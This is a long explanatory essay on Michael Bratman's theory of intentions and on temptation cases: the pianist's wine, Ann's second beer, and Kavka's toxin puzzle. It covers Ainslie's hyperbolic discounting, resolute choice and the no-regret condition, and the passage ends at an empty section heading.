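# Bratman's temptation case: when it is rational to keep a plan to limit one's drinking

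## Intentions, plans and the problem of temptation

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher at Stanford University, has worked since the 1990s on what it is rational for someone to do when they planned to drink little tonight, now prefer to drink more, and knew all along that this would happen. The question belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to intend and to act, and to the theory of practical rationality, which studies what makes a choice reasonable for the person making it. Bratman has told the story with several characters: a pianist with a performance after dinner, a keen reader called Ann who also likes beer, a diner with a rule of one glass of wine, and a guest at a party. His answer has changed over the years, but it has always started from a theory of what intentions are for, which he set out in the 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* and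 refined in 1992.

### What plans are for

Philosophers have often explained intention in terms of desire and belief. Suppose a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. On this approach, his intention is nothing more than the right relation between that desire, that belief and the movement of his arm. In his 1992 essay *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman starts instead with intentions about the future and asks what role they play in people's lives. For him, an intention is a commitment to act later that settles what to do and guides further planning. A plan is a set of such commitments, usually with many details still undecided.

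Bratman gives the example of a trip home. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. There is a limousine in the afternoon, but he has already planned to see an old friend then, which rules out the limousine before he weighs the options. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by comparing speed and convenience with cost. His intention to fly home also lets his spouse plan to meet him when he arrives. A person's plans have to be consistent with one another and with what the person believes, and the person has to work out how to carry them out in good time. Otherwise, Bratman could have no way to get to the airport for his flight.

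Bratman gives two reasons for planning rather than deciding everything on the spot. First, deliberation takes time and attention, which people have in limited supply. Second, much of what people want depends on coordination, with others and with themselves at later times. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, adds that coordination requires people to predict their own conduct reliably, although they understand little of the complicated mechanisms that produce it.

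For any of this to work, intentions need stability, meaning that they resist being reopened or dropped to some degree. Suppose the traveller reconsidered his Sunday flight every time he heard of something pleasant to do on Monday. Each time he would also have to rethink the friend, the cab and the spouse at the airport, and before long neither he nor anyone else would arrange anything around his word. Stability comes in degrees. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes a passage from Bratman's 1987 book that imagines one person who rethinks a plan at the slightest surprise and another who would do so only for something like an earthquake. Neither extreme looks sensible, so the theory needs an account of how much stability is reasonable.

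### When to reopen a settled question

On one view, a plan gives a person no reason to act beyond the reasons that led to it. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given what one now knows, and saw no general reason to act on the intention if that judgment turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading and uses the example of a night out to argue against it.

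Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If they learn that they cannot get in, they must reconsider, because they cannot rationally go on intending to go. If they learn of one more reason to see the play, they have no cause to reconsider. They might instead find at the theatre that the tickets cost more than they expected, though they have the money. Bratman calls this a prima facie trigger, a discovery that might lead a reasonable person to reconsider but does not by itself require it.

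Suppose people who have decided to go to the theatre would switch to a concert if they reconsidered. This doesn't mean they should reconsider. Reconsidering takes time, and other arrangements may depend on the first decision, so the trouble of working out whether to switch can outweigh the gain from switching. In that case they can reasonably go to the theatre, even though they would reasonably have gone to the concert if they had reconsidered. This result is central to Bratman's claim that intentions are commitments.

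Nobody can make that comparison of costs every time something unexpected happens, because making it takes more deliberation. People mostly rely on habits of treating some things as problems and letting others pass. Bratman therefore assesses nonreconsideration, which means leaving a settled question closed, at two levels. At the upper level, a habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the person's rational desires is good enough, even if it isn't the best possible. At the lower level, he asks only whether the person left the question closed on a particular occasion out of a reasonable habit. If so, and if they had good grounds for the intention when they formed it, it is reasonable for them to still have it and to carry it out.

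The habit of sticking to plans does more than save time. People make an effort to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely cancels. A writer who knows that they do not drop projects at the first excuse can justify the sacrifices that the early stages of a book require.

For Bratman, the intention to go to the theatre shapes which questions come up and which options are open. Its authority rests on how the whole practice of planning helps the person satisfy their desires. He does not count the intention as one more ordinary reason for going, because people could then strengthen the case for any foolish act simply by deciding on it, a difficulty that philosophers call bootstrapping.

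### The charge of rule worship

Two-level theories have a history in ethics, as does the standard objection to them. Some utilitarians hold that one should judge acts by rules, and rules by the consequences of adopting them. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, asked why a person who ultimately cares about consequences should keep a rule when they know that breaking it will do more good. He called keeping it in such a case "superstitious rule-worship". His example is a nautical almanac that is right in 99 per cent of cases. If a sailor has made the long calculation directly, is sure of it, and finds that the almanac disagrees, it would be absurd for the sailor to go by the almanac.

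Smart conceded that it can be sensible to follow a rule when people have grounds to doubt their own reasoning. A sailor who suspects mistakes in the direct calculation may sensibly trust the almanac, and a person thinking about divorce, who is likely to exaggerate their own unhappiness and underrate the harm to the children, may do better to follow the common rule. Smart thought that without such grounds there is no reason to follow the rule.

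The objection also applies to habits. Suppose the theatre-goer has a good general habit of ignoring surprises about price, but sees clearly tonight that switching to the concert would be worth the trouble. They approve of the habit because it serves their desires, so it is unclear why they should follow it on a night when it does not. Bratman points out that this difficulty arises for what he calls reflective agents, people who want to justify both their general habits and their particular acts. Such a person would have to believe that the habit is good because of its effects and also that they should follow it now despite its effects.

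Bratman narrows the theory so that habits settle only cases where it is not obvious whether to reconsider. When it is obvious to someone that they would do better to reopen the question, they must reopen it, just as they must on learning that the plan is impossible. This holds only if they have no special reason to distrust their own judgement, a condition that preserves Smart's concession. The alternative would be to keep the theory as it was and expect every good habit to include an exception for obvious cases. Bratman thinks good habits would normally include one, but this cannot be guaranteed if habits are judged by their results, because a habit without the exception might turn out to have better results.

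The philosopher Edward McClennen had argued in 1990 that Bratman's premises led further than this, using a version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a sickening but harmless toxin the next afternoon and who would in fact drink it. The money arrives in the morning, before the drinking. A person with a firm policy of carrying out such plans would collect it, and McClennen saw this as a problem of coordination between earlier and later selves, the kind of problem that plans are supposed to solve. Bratman replied that by the afternoon drinking the toxin will obviously bring only sickness, and that only a theory without his restriction could recommend it. He did allow that an engineer designing an artificial planner might reasonably build in the unrestricted policy, because the engineer only chooses policies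 and never has to justify a particular act as the one performing it.

In 1993, McClennen and Laura DeHelian replied that Bratman had attacked a view McClennen did not hold. They maintained that McClennen's 1990 book defended a different approach to planning, which also reduces the problem of rule worship and needs no separate standards for people and machines. As far as they could see, nothing in Bratman's central account of plans kept him from adopting this approach.

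### The diner who reconsiders

The examples so far have mostly involved surprises, but nothing has surprised the diner. In the morning they prefer a clear head after dinner to another drink. At dinner they briefly prefer the drink, and afterwards their earlier preference will return. A preference, or evaluative ranking, is how a person orders the available options at a given time in light of what matters to them. Temptation, as the word is used here, is a foreseen and temporary change in that ranking in favour of breaking a plan.

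The change in preference involves no compulsion. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort 2023) quotes a passage about Ann, whose new preference for a second beer "is not experienced by her as compulsive". She can stop, and the question is whether she has reason to. The diner hasn't learned anything new either. They knew in the morning how the wine would taste, how it would affect the rest of the evening and that they would want it anyway, so nothing here corresponds to the more expensive theatre ticket.

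The diner also differs from a person who takes a drink while judging that it would be better not to. That person's ranking still favours stopping, and the only puzzle is why they fail to follow it, whereas the diner's ranking has changed. Gold (2021) describes the puzzle as a temporary shift in the judgement of what it is best to do at the time of action. The philosopher Richard Holton, whom Bruxvoort discusses, calls this judgement shift and holds that temptation often works by corrupting a person's judgement as well as by overpowering it. An awkward result is that the diner who refuses the drink acts against their present judgement.

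The rationality in question is instrumental, which Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, explains as rationality relative to the person's own current values, policies, cares and commitments. A doctor may think the evening's drinking is a bad idea whatever the diner prefers, and may be right, but that is a criticism of the diner's ends. Philosophers commonly assume that what is instrumentally rational, all things considered, depends on how the person ranks the options at the time of action. By that standard, the diner should drink. Bruxvoort does not accept this assumption, arguing that it borrows too much, and too uncritically, from economic theories of rational choice. Bratman is more cautious. He grants that the present ranking normally determines what is rational, and looks for a reason why a plan might prevail over it in a case like this.

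Bratman's 1992 account partly solves the problem. A diner who habitually treats the question as closed, and does not reconsider it when offered another glass, abstains reasonably. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) still regards this as a good strategy much of the time. He also mentions side bets. Someone who bets in the morning that they will stay sober has a new reason to do so by the evening. If the bet is large enough, though, they will rank staying sober above drinking at dinner, and the conflict disappears. The hard case is the diner who has made no bet and stops to consider whether to have the drink.

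The value of the habit could explain why it was reasonable for that diner not to reconsider, but the diner has now reopened the question. In a note to the 1992 essay, discussing the toxin puzzle, Bratman says that a person who reconsiders from scratch should be concerned with what will happen from then on. By the diner's present ranking, the rest of the evening will be better with the drink. Telling the diner to abstain because abstaining is a good habit in general would be like telling Smart's sailor to follow the almanac after he has worked out that it is wrong.

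The clause about distrust may not help here. The sailor who doubts the calculation fears a mistake in it, but the diner need not have made any mistake about the wine or its effects. A diner who has been through this before knows that their ranking will change back by morning, but a preference can be brief without being mistaken. Bratman also observes that a person at the moment of temptation will think their earlier and later evaluations are the mistaken ones.

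By 2005 Bratman was saying that it is "not clear" how to extend his account of nonreconsideration to someone who does reconsider. He thought that the general usefulness of stable plans still creates a presumption in favour of keeping the plan. Normally, however, a present ranking that puts a particular alternative strictly higher is enough to overcome this presumption. People form their plans on the basis of their rankings, and to keep the plan regardless would be "policy worship", a version of Smart's complaint. If it is rational for the diner to turn down the drink, this ranking must have some feature, which most rankings lack, that stops it from overriding the plan.

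## The pianist and the wine: Bratman's argument with Ainslie

In the essay *Planning and Temptation*, Bratman imagines that he is a pianist who plays at a club every night. Before each performance he has dinner with a friend, who offers him good wine. He loves wine, but he plays worse after drinking it. In the morning he wants to turn the wine down, because playing well matters more to him. At dinner he prefers the wine, and after dinner he again cares more about how he plays. Like Ann, he is not a compulsive drinker, as Palma (2000) points out in a review of *Faces of Intention*.

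The pianist plans to drink nothing, while in some of Bratman's later examples the plan only limits the drinking. The diner in Bratman (2005) would enjoy two glasses, but a second would get in the way of work after dinner.

May, Friedman and Clark (1996) published the essay in their collection *Mind and Morals*, and Bratman's *Curriculum Vitae* (2014) also dates it to 1996. Some lists give 1995, perhaps because the library record for the collection has a date code from May 1995. Bratman had given a paper at a conference called "Mind and Morals" in April 1994, and he reprinted the essay in his own collection, *Faces of Intention*, in 1999.

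In the essay, Bratman argues with George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist who studies why people's preferences reverse as a reward gets close and how people sometimes resist anyway. Ainslie's theory covers the person whom Bratman's habit of nonreconsideration leaves out. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) tries to explain how people resist a temptation while giving it their full attention, and he objects to theories on which they succeed only by putting the tempting option out of their minds just before they choose.

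### Why the preference reverses

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists have traditionally assumed that a reward loses a constant proportion of its remaining value for each unit of delay, which they call exponential discounting. On that assumption, the pianist would never change his mind. Suppose he values the wine at 50 and playing well at 90, and the performance comes two hours after the wine. If a reward keeps 80 per cent of its value for each hour of delay, playing well is worth 57.6 to him when the wine arrives, and he turns the wine down. If it keeps only 70 per cent, playing well is worth 44.1 and he drinks, but he would also have preferred the wine that morning. Moving both rewards further away reduces their values by the same proportion, so he still prefers the same one.

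Ainslie argues that people discount hyperbolically. The formula he uses, which Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, credit to the psychologist James Mazur, is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of the reward, A is its value if it came at once, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience. As an illustration, take the same pianist and set k at 0.5 per hour. Ten hours before dinner, the wine is worth 50/6, or 8.3, and playing well, which is twelve hours away, is worth 90/7, or 12.9. He plans to abstain. At dinner the wine is worth its full 50, while playing well is still two hours off and is worth 90/2, or 45. The order switches half an hour before dinner, when each is worth 40. In the morning, the extra two hours only raise the divisor from 6 to 7. At the table they double it.

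Ainslie reports a good deal of evidence for reversals like this. In one experiment, people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often changed their minds when both payments were delayed by another three years. In another, described by Ainslie and Monterosso, more than nine in ten participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash award to a larger, later one as the delays to both increased. Pigeons show the same pattern, and some will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent them from later choosing a smaller, sooner portion of food.

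Many economists prefer David Laibson's rival formula. On Laibson's model, people discount the future at a steady rate but reduce the value of everything that is not immediate by a further fraction, so the wine suddenly gains an advantage when it is on the table. Some of Laibson's followers attribute this advantage to aroused appetite. Ainslie replies that people also procrastinate over dull tasks that arouse no appetite, and that the people choosing between $50 and $100 reversed their preference although neither sum was immediate. Bratman's problem arises on either model, because the pianist can foresee the reversal and has to decide what to do about it.

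The formula explains why the pianist's ranking changes, but not which ranking he should follow. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that rationality might mean avoiding temporary changes of preference, or choosing what one would choose from the greatest distance in time. By either standard the pianist should abstain, even though drinking would maximise his discounted reward at dinner. But Bratman set out to examine the standard view that one should follow one's ranking at the time of action. Someone who starts from that view would still want to know why the pianist's distant preference should have any authority over him at dinner.

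Hyperbolic discounting also does not describe the weakness of a person who drinks while judging that it would be better not to. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Ainslie's 2001 book, *Breakdown of Will*, observes that his theory concerns inconsistency over time and will disappoint philosophers who want to understand such a person.

### Tonight as a precedent

Ainslie thinks people use personal rules to resist temptation. The pianist treats tonight's choice as a test case for similar dinners to come. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) states the pianist's reasoning as two conditionals: if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future, and if I don't, I won't. Someone who believes both compares a series of evenings with wine to a series of good performances, instead of comparing one evening's wine with one evening's music.

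To see how this could help, suppose the dinners are 24 hours apart and the pianist adds up the discounted values at tonight's table. Counting only tonight, wine leads by five points. Tomorrow's wine is worth 3.8 to him now and tomorrow's good performance 6.4, so including tomorrow cuts the lead to 2.4. With three nights in the bundle, wine is still ahead, by 55.8 to 54.9. With four, abstaining is barely ahead, by 57.3 to 57.2, and with ten it is ahead by 64.5 to 61.3.

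Bundling works here because hyperbolic values fall steeply with delay at first and then level off, so distant performances still carry some weight. Bundling would not help an exponential discounter, because if he preferred the wine tonight, he would prefer it in every pair of rewards, and adding the pairs together could not reverse that preference.

The rule depends on what the pianist counts as a similar occasion. Ainslie notes that people often give in to temptation when they find a loophole in their resolve. If the friend brings a rare bottle on his birthday, the pianist may tell himself that drinking it doesn't predict what he will do on ordinary nights. A plan to drink nothing gives him fewer such loopholes than a plan to drink moderately.

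Ainslie himself says that researchers have studied bundling less than any of his other main predictions. They have largely confirmed that preferences reverse and that people commit themselves in advance, but these findings do not establish that willpower works by precedent.

### Evidence or cause?

Bratman asks why tonight's choice should bear on later nights. The pianist may know from experience that he tends to go on as he begins, so if he abstains tonight, he has good reason to expect to abstain tomorrow. But in a passage Palma quotes, Bratman says that abstaining tonight might be "merely evidence of an underlying tendency" to abstain. The pianist's reasoning works only if tonight's choice is also a cause of the later ones.

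Otherwise, Bratman argues, he is reasoning like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. The night before, a billionaire who almost always predicts people's choices correctly put a million dollars in the closed box if he predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that the player would take both. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there, but it cannot put the money there, because the billionaire has already made his decision.

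Many philosophers conclude that the player should take both boxes, since the second adds a thousand dollars whatever is in the first. The pianist can construct the same argument at dinner. Here are the values for four nights, on the numbers already used:

| | He abstains on the next three nights | He drinks on the next three nights |
|---|---|---|
| He abstains tonight | 57.3 | 52.2 |
| He drinks tonight | 62.3 | 57.2 |

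The pianist with a personal rule compares 57.3 with 57.2 and abstains. But if nothing he does tonight affects the next three nights, he should compare the figures within each column, and in both columns drinking tonight is better by five points. The best outcome, as he values them tonight, is to drink now and abstain from tomorrow on.

Ainslie answers that a person's choices change his predictions about himself, and these predictions help determine his later choices. He calls this recursive self-prediction. If the pianist drinks tonight, he will remember it tomorrow and be less confident that he will abstain on later nights. He will then see less at stake in tomorrow's choice, which makes him more likely to drink again. Abstaining tonight has the opposite effect.

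If this is how it works, tonight's choice has a causal influence on later ones, and an ordinary theory of rationality can explain why the pianist should take that influence into account. For that influence to justify abstaining tonight, given the illustrative values and ten nights at stake, abstaining would have to raise his chance of abstaining on each later night by about 61 percentage points. With thirty nights, the figure is about 42. These are large effects for a single glass of wine, though the required effect would be smaller if the wine and the music were closer in value to him at dinner. A pianist who has kept his rule for years might also reasonably believe that one lapse would do little damage, in which case the theory gives him less reason to abstain tonight than it gives a beginner.

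Controlled experiments on such effects are hard to design, and Ainslie has defended thought experiments as a way to test theories of the will. In one of his examples, a smoker who is trying to quit learns that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. She then has little reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her. The same is true if she learns instead that she will never smoke again after today. Ainslie concludes that the present cigarette matters to her as a precedent, and only while her future smoking is in doubt.

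The example makes it plausible that people do think about precedents, but it doesn't answer Bratman's argument. A player in Newcomb's problem who could see into the closed box would also lose any reason to leave the second box behind, because people who already know the outcome don't need their choice as evidence of it. The smoker would therefore react the same way whether her choice was a cause of her later smoking or only a sign of it.

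Holton discusses a related worry about people who act to send themselves a signal. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people kept their hands in cold water for longer when they believed this indicated a strong heart. Holding on deliberately spoils the test, because it doesn't make the heart any stronger. Holton suggests that resisting temptation may be different. A person who refuses a cigarette to think of herself as someone who can refuse really has refused one. This answers the charge that the pianist's abstaining is fake. But it doesn't show that he will abstain tomorrow because he abstained tonight, and the later nights were supposed to make abstaining tonight the better choice.

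Bratman and Ainslie also ask somewhat different questions. Ainslie wants to know how people manage to resist temptation, and he could be right that they do it by treating each choice as a precedent, even if that reasoning is poor. Bratman wants to know whether a pianist who understands his own situation has good reason to turn down the wine.

### Bargaining with an earlier self

Ainslie describes the relation between a person's successive states of motivation as a kind of bargaining, modelled on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they expect to meet many times, each has a reason to cooperate, because the other can punish cheating at the next meeting. In Ainslie's account, tonight's pianist cooperates by abstaining so that the pianists of later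 nights will abstain too.

The idea has some everyday appeal. *Negotiating with myself* (2016), published by the London School of Economics (LSE), gives the example of someone who allows themselves coffee and television now in exchange for grading five more papers before dinner. The deal seems to benefit each "time slice" involved, meaning the person at a particular time.

Bratman objects that the earlier party has gone by the time the later one acts. Once the coffee is finished, the self who offered it is no longer there to insist on grading the papers or to take the coffee back. Similarly, tomorrow's pianist cannot punish tonight's for drinking. Two neighbours who help each other with the harvest each have a reason to keep the bargain, because the other can withhold help next year, but the pianist's case has no equivalent.

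Ainslie has conceded that a later self cannot retaliate against an earlier one. He replies that the pianist still faces a danger of the same kind, because a lapse tonight makes further lapses more likely, and tonight's pianist already cares to some degree about the later performances. This is reasonable, but it no longer requires two parties. One person who cares about his future playing and believes that tonight's choice will affect it has all the reason to abstain that the bargaining story was supposed to provide. Ainslie still relies on the claim about self-prediction, and Bratman has already asked for evidence that the link it describes is causal.

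### Choosing a policy for every night

Bratman's own proposal starts from the idea that people can decide about more than one night at a time. A planning agent can adopt a policy, a general intention covering a kind of occasion. The pianist can therefore choose between turning the wine down every night and drinking it every night. By the values used above, a policy of abstaining for thirty nights is worth 72.9 to him at tonight's dinner and a policy of drinking is worth 66.0, so he prefers to abstain every night even while the wine is in front of him.

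This avoids the difficulty about evidence. An intention to abstain on later nights normally helps cause the abstaining, since intentions are meant to control later conduct. It also removes the need for a bargain, because one person is planning a stretch of his own life. Palma praises this attention to long-term commitments but doubts that it would be a practical psychological aid. That doubt is fair, but Bratman is mainly trying to show that resisting can be rational, which may be true even if the reasoning is hard to act on.

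A more serious difficulty is that the pianist has a third policy, which is to drink tonight and abstain on the other twenty-nine nights. At dinner this is worth 77.9 to him, five points more than abstaining every night. If planning agents can choose among policies, it is not obvious why he should exclude this one.

Bratman might answer that tonight is just like any other night, so a pianist who makes an exception now should expect to make another tomorrow, and could not count on carrying out the policy of starting tomorrow. But if the pianist expects to prefer an exception tomorrow and to act on that preference, he should expect this even if he abstains tonight, so he could not count on carrying out the policy of abstaining throughout either. To prefer abstaining throughout on these grounds, he would have to think that abstaining tonight makes him more likely to abstain tomorrow, which is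 the causal claim that Bratman asked Ainslie to support.

The proposal explains the morning better. Ten hours before dinner, the pianist values abstaining tonight at 12.9 and drinking tonight at 8.3, so he has no reason to want an exception for tonight. He can reasonably adopt a policy that covers every dinner, including this one. If he then goes through dinner without reconsidering the policy, Bratman's earlier account of stable intentions explains why that is reasonable too. If he does reconsider, he will prefer to start tomorrow, and having chosen the policy this morning does not by itself give him a reason to set that preference aside.

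## Ann's second beer and the no-regret condition

At dinner, the pianist would rather drink tonight and start abstaining tomorrow. Bratman returned to this problem in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, first published in 1998 in a volume of essays for Gregory Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle. He now looked for a reason to resist in how people will later see what they did. He also discussed the toxin puzzle, in which carrying out the plan looks foolish. He wanted a principle that would let people resist a drink without also committing them to swallowing the toxin.

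### The beer and the toxin

Ann likes fine beer at dinner and a good book afterwards, but after more than one beer she cannot concentrate on reading. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book to more beer and no book. Each evening, after her first beer, she prefers a second beer to reading. After dinner she returns to her original preference. A passage Alberts quotes in *Bratman on Intending* makes clear that she knows all along that this will happen.

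In the version of the toxin puzzle that McClennen put to Bratman, the billionaire pays only people who would drink the toxin, which makes them ill for a day. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the billionaire pays for the intention alone. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and once the money has arrived, the person is free not to drink. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or signing away one's fortune to a hated political party if one fails to drink.

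The money is harder to get than it looks, because someone who plans to collect the million and then not drink the toxin does not intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this at midnight. Kavka explains the difficulty by treating intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The million is a reason to intend to drink, but the person has no reason to drink. He compares intending with believing, since people cannot believe something just because they would like to.

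In Bratman's version of the toxin puzzle, the person must form the intention on Monday, would get the money on Tuesday and would drink the toxin on Wednesday. As in Ann's case, the plan looks best when the person considers adopting it, and they can foresee that they will prefer to abandon it when the time comes. Yet Bratman thinks that Ann should keep to her plan and stop at one beer, but that nobody should drink the toxin.

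### Sophistication and resolution

Two principles make it hard to reach both verdicts. The first, Bratman's linking principle, applies to plans that people form by deliberating, for a time when they will still control what they do. A person cannot rationally settle on such a plan while believing that they rationally should abandon it when the time comes. The principle concerns what the person *should* do, so someone who fears that they will weaken can still make a plan, provided they think that weakening would be a mistake. The second, which Bratman calls the standard view, is the familiar assumption that what is instrumentally rational depends on the person's ranking at the time of action. It implies that the diner should drink.

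Suppose Ann accepts both the standard view and the linking principle. After the first beer she will rank the second above her book, so by the standard view it will be rational to drink it. She knows this before dinner, so by the linking principle she cannot rationally plan to stop at one. This approach, on which people plan only what they will favour when the time comes, is called sophistication. It also rules out the toxin plan. The person will prefer not to drink the toxin on Wednesday, so they cannot rationally form the intention on Monday, and they do not get the million.

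Sophistication can leave a person worse off, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma shows in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). She imagines someone who wants to watch one episode of a television series in a coffee break. At the start, they rank one episode first, none second and two last. After the first episode, they rank two first, one second and none last. They foresee that one episode will lead to two, and at the start they prefer none to two, so they leave the television off. Yet they prefer one episode to none both before and during the temptation. Ann would be in the same position if she gave up beer altogether to protect her reading.

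Defenders of resolution keep the linking principle and reject the standard view. They hold that if a plan was best when the person adopted it, it is rational to carry it out unless unanticipated information turns up or the person's basic values change. Ann's brief preference for a second beer is neither, so she should stop at one. But nothing unexpected happens in the toxin case either, so on this view a resolute person can form the intention on Monday, collect the money on Tuesday and drink the toxin on Wednesday.

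McClennen, who defended resolution in his 1990 book, argues that it can make a person better off by their own ranking at every stage. The television viewer who sticks to one episode does better than the sophisticated viewer by both rankings. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* adds that planning saves scarce resources, which the person values both when making the plan and when carrying it out. This defence also applies to the toxin case, because even on Wednesday the person would rather have the million and a day's illness than neither.

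Thoma thinks McClennen's argument depends on an analogy with cooperation between people, and that the analogy fails. If Ann before dinner and Ann at dinner are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. If they are the same agent, she has changed her mind about what she wants. Thoma compares her to a farmer whose neighbour promised to help with his harvest, but who has since come to dislike the neighbour and wants to harvest alone. There is no reason for the neighbour to force the help on him.

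David Gauthier defended a similar approach by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises his argument in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, the aim of rational choice is that one's life go best, so the right way to deliberate is whichever way makes it go best, even if it sometimes selects an act that does not. A passage quoted by Mintoff (2022) in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* gives Gauthier's condition for keeping a commitment, which is that the person must expect their life to go better than if they had made no commitment. Someone who becomes a millionaire by intending to drink a toxin that causes a day's illness can meet this condition, so on Gauthier's account they should drink it.

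For Ann, the result depends on what she would have done without a plan. If she would have avoided beer, then even at dinner she prefers one beer and the book to having no beer, and she should keep the plan. If she would have drunk several beers, she now prefers that to one beer and the book, and the condition gives her no reason to stop. Thoma also objects more generally to Gauthier's idea of judging ways of deliberating by how well they serve Ann's preferences. Those preferences have changed after the first beer, so the way of deliberating she now ranks highest is one that lets her have the second.

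Gauthier himself came to doubt whether his argument covered temptation. In 1997 he proposed relying on vanishing point preferences, his term for preferences about similar choices in the distant future. Ann wants her second beer tonight, but she may still prefer to stop at one on other nights. Like the pianist, however, she could prefer a policy that makes an exception for tonight. Thoma argues that instrumental rationality alone does not require her to treat similar nights alike.

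Bratman objects that resolution does not do justice to the fact that people are "temporally and causally located". On Wednesday the money is already in the bank, and the person can affect only what happens from then on. In his lecture notes, Holton puts the worry in terms of agency, because a resolute person seems more like a machine locked into a plan than someone deciding what to do. But at dinner Ann, too, can affect only what happens from then on, and she prefers the beer. Bratman needs a reason for Ann to keep her plan that is not also a reason for the person to keep theirs on Wednesday.

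### Looking back from plan's end

Bratman's no-regret condition is met when, at plan's end, a person would be glad to have kept their plan and would regret having broken it. When it is met, he concludes that, other things being equal, the person should keep the plan even though they now prefer to abandon it.

The plan's end is a later time, within the plan's span, from which the person looks back on what they did. Ann's plan covers the whole evening, including the reading, so she looks back after dinner, when she again prefers the book. She is then glad if she stopped at one beer and wishes she had if she didn't. The later time must fall within the plan's span because feelings about a decision can keep changing. Ann might remember the evening fondly ten years later because of the beer, but that would not give her a reason to order another one now.

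The phrase "other things being equal" makes the conclusion provisional. Expected regret supports keeping the plan, but other considerations may count against it. The two clauses also do not specify how strong the regret has to be.

The toxin plan fails both of Bratman's clauses. At plan's end, a person who drank the toxin is ill for no benefit, and a person who didn't drink it has nothing to regret. The person who drank may be glad to have intended to drink, been paid and drunk, compared with never having had the money, which is the comparison Gauthier would make. But Bratman's clauses concern only whether they are glad to have stuck with the plan when they could have dropped it.

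| | Ann's second beer | The toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | She cannot rationally plan to stop at one. If she has a first beer, she should have the second. | Do not drink. One cannot rationally form the intention, so there is no million. |
| Resolution | She should plan to stop at one, and do so. | Form the intention, collect the million and drink. |
| No-regret condition | She should plan to stop at one, and do so. | Do not drink. One cannot rationally form the intention, so there is no million. |

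Readers disagree about whether Bratman thinks a person can rationally form the toxin intention. Alberts reports him as holding that the person should form it on Monday and then not drink on Wednesday, and objects that nobody can intend to do what they know they will not do. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, counts Bratman among the philosophers who think a person cannot form the intention. The linking principle supports Hinchman's reading. Under that principle, a person who knows on Monday that they should abandon the plan on Wednesday cannot rationally settle on it by deliberating. Alberts is therefore objecting to a view that Bratman's own principle rules out.

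Bratman's linking principle is a condition on forming an intention rationally, so it does not show that the intention is impossible in every sense. In *So Why Can't You Intend to Drink the Toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) distinguishes conditions of this kind from those without which an attitude would not be an intention at all. Someone who violates only a condition of rationality might still acquire the intention by hypnosis.

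Ann might still ask why she should care at dinner about how she will feel afterwards. According to Bruxvoort, Bratman answers that anyone who recognises that they exist over time must have some concern for their future. Ann is also in the middle of an evening she has planned, and her plan includes the time when she will look back on it. The person in the toxin case can look ahead in the same way, but will foresee no regret that supports drinking the toxin.

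This explains why Ann's later attitude is relevant, but it is harder to see why it should prevail. She could care how she will feel later and still prefer the second beer. Thoma points out that most people care to some extent how they will view their decisions, but rarely care only about that. If later regret were just one more unpleasant effect of drinking, Ann could already have counted it when she ranked the beer first. Bratman needs that regret to have an authority that her present ranking does not take into account.

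### Yuri's two loves

Holton tests the condition with the case of Yuri, who loves two women, Tonia and Lara. Whenever he sees one of them, he feels sure he belongs with her and promises to stay for good, until he sees the other and makes her the same promise. His life keeps bringing him back to each of them, and as he abandons one commitment after another, they all lose trust in one another. All three can see that he should choose one woman, stay with her and rearrange his life accordingly.

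Yuri's case may nevertheless fail the no-regret condition. If he is contented by nature, he will be happy with whichever woman he ends up with, so he would not regret breaking his commitment. If he is discontented, he will be unhappy either way, so he would not be glad to have kept it. He might also keep wavering between happiness and regret whatever he does. If he should keep his commitment in all these cases, the no-regret condition is not necessary for rationally keeping a plan.

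Bratman could reply that he never needed the no-regret condition to be necessary for rationally keeping a plan. In the argument Alberts quotes, meeting the two clauses supports keeping a plan, but it does not follow that a person should break every plan that fails to meet them. Yuri has other reasons to persist, including the harm each change does to two other people and his own need for a settled life. Bratman's earlier account of stable intentions could also explain why Yuri should not reopen the question every time he sees the other woman. Ann, by contrast, has already reopened the question, and no one else is relying on her to read.

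The reply works if the condition is only one way of justifying resistance to a present preference. But Holton presents it as a further requirement on plans, and if Bratman intended it that way, Yuri is a serious counterexample. Even on the more modest reading, Bratman has to allow that people sometimes have good reason to stick with plans when looking back would give them no guidance. Holton's own solution relies more on not reconsidering. A resolute person can reasonably decline to reopen the questions of what to do and what would be best, so the change of judgement that temptation might cause never happens. In his 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton disagrees with Bratman about when it is rational to keep a resolution, according to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

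### The toxin before a lecture

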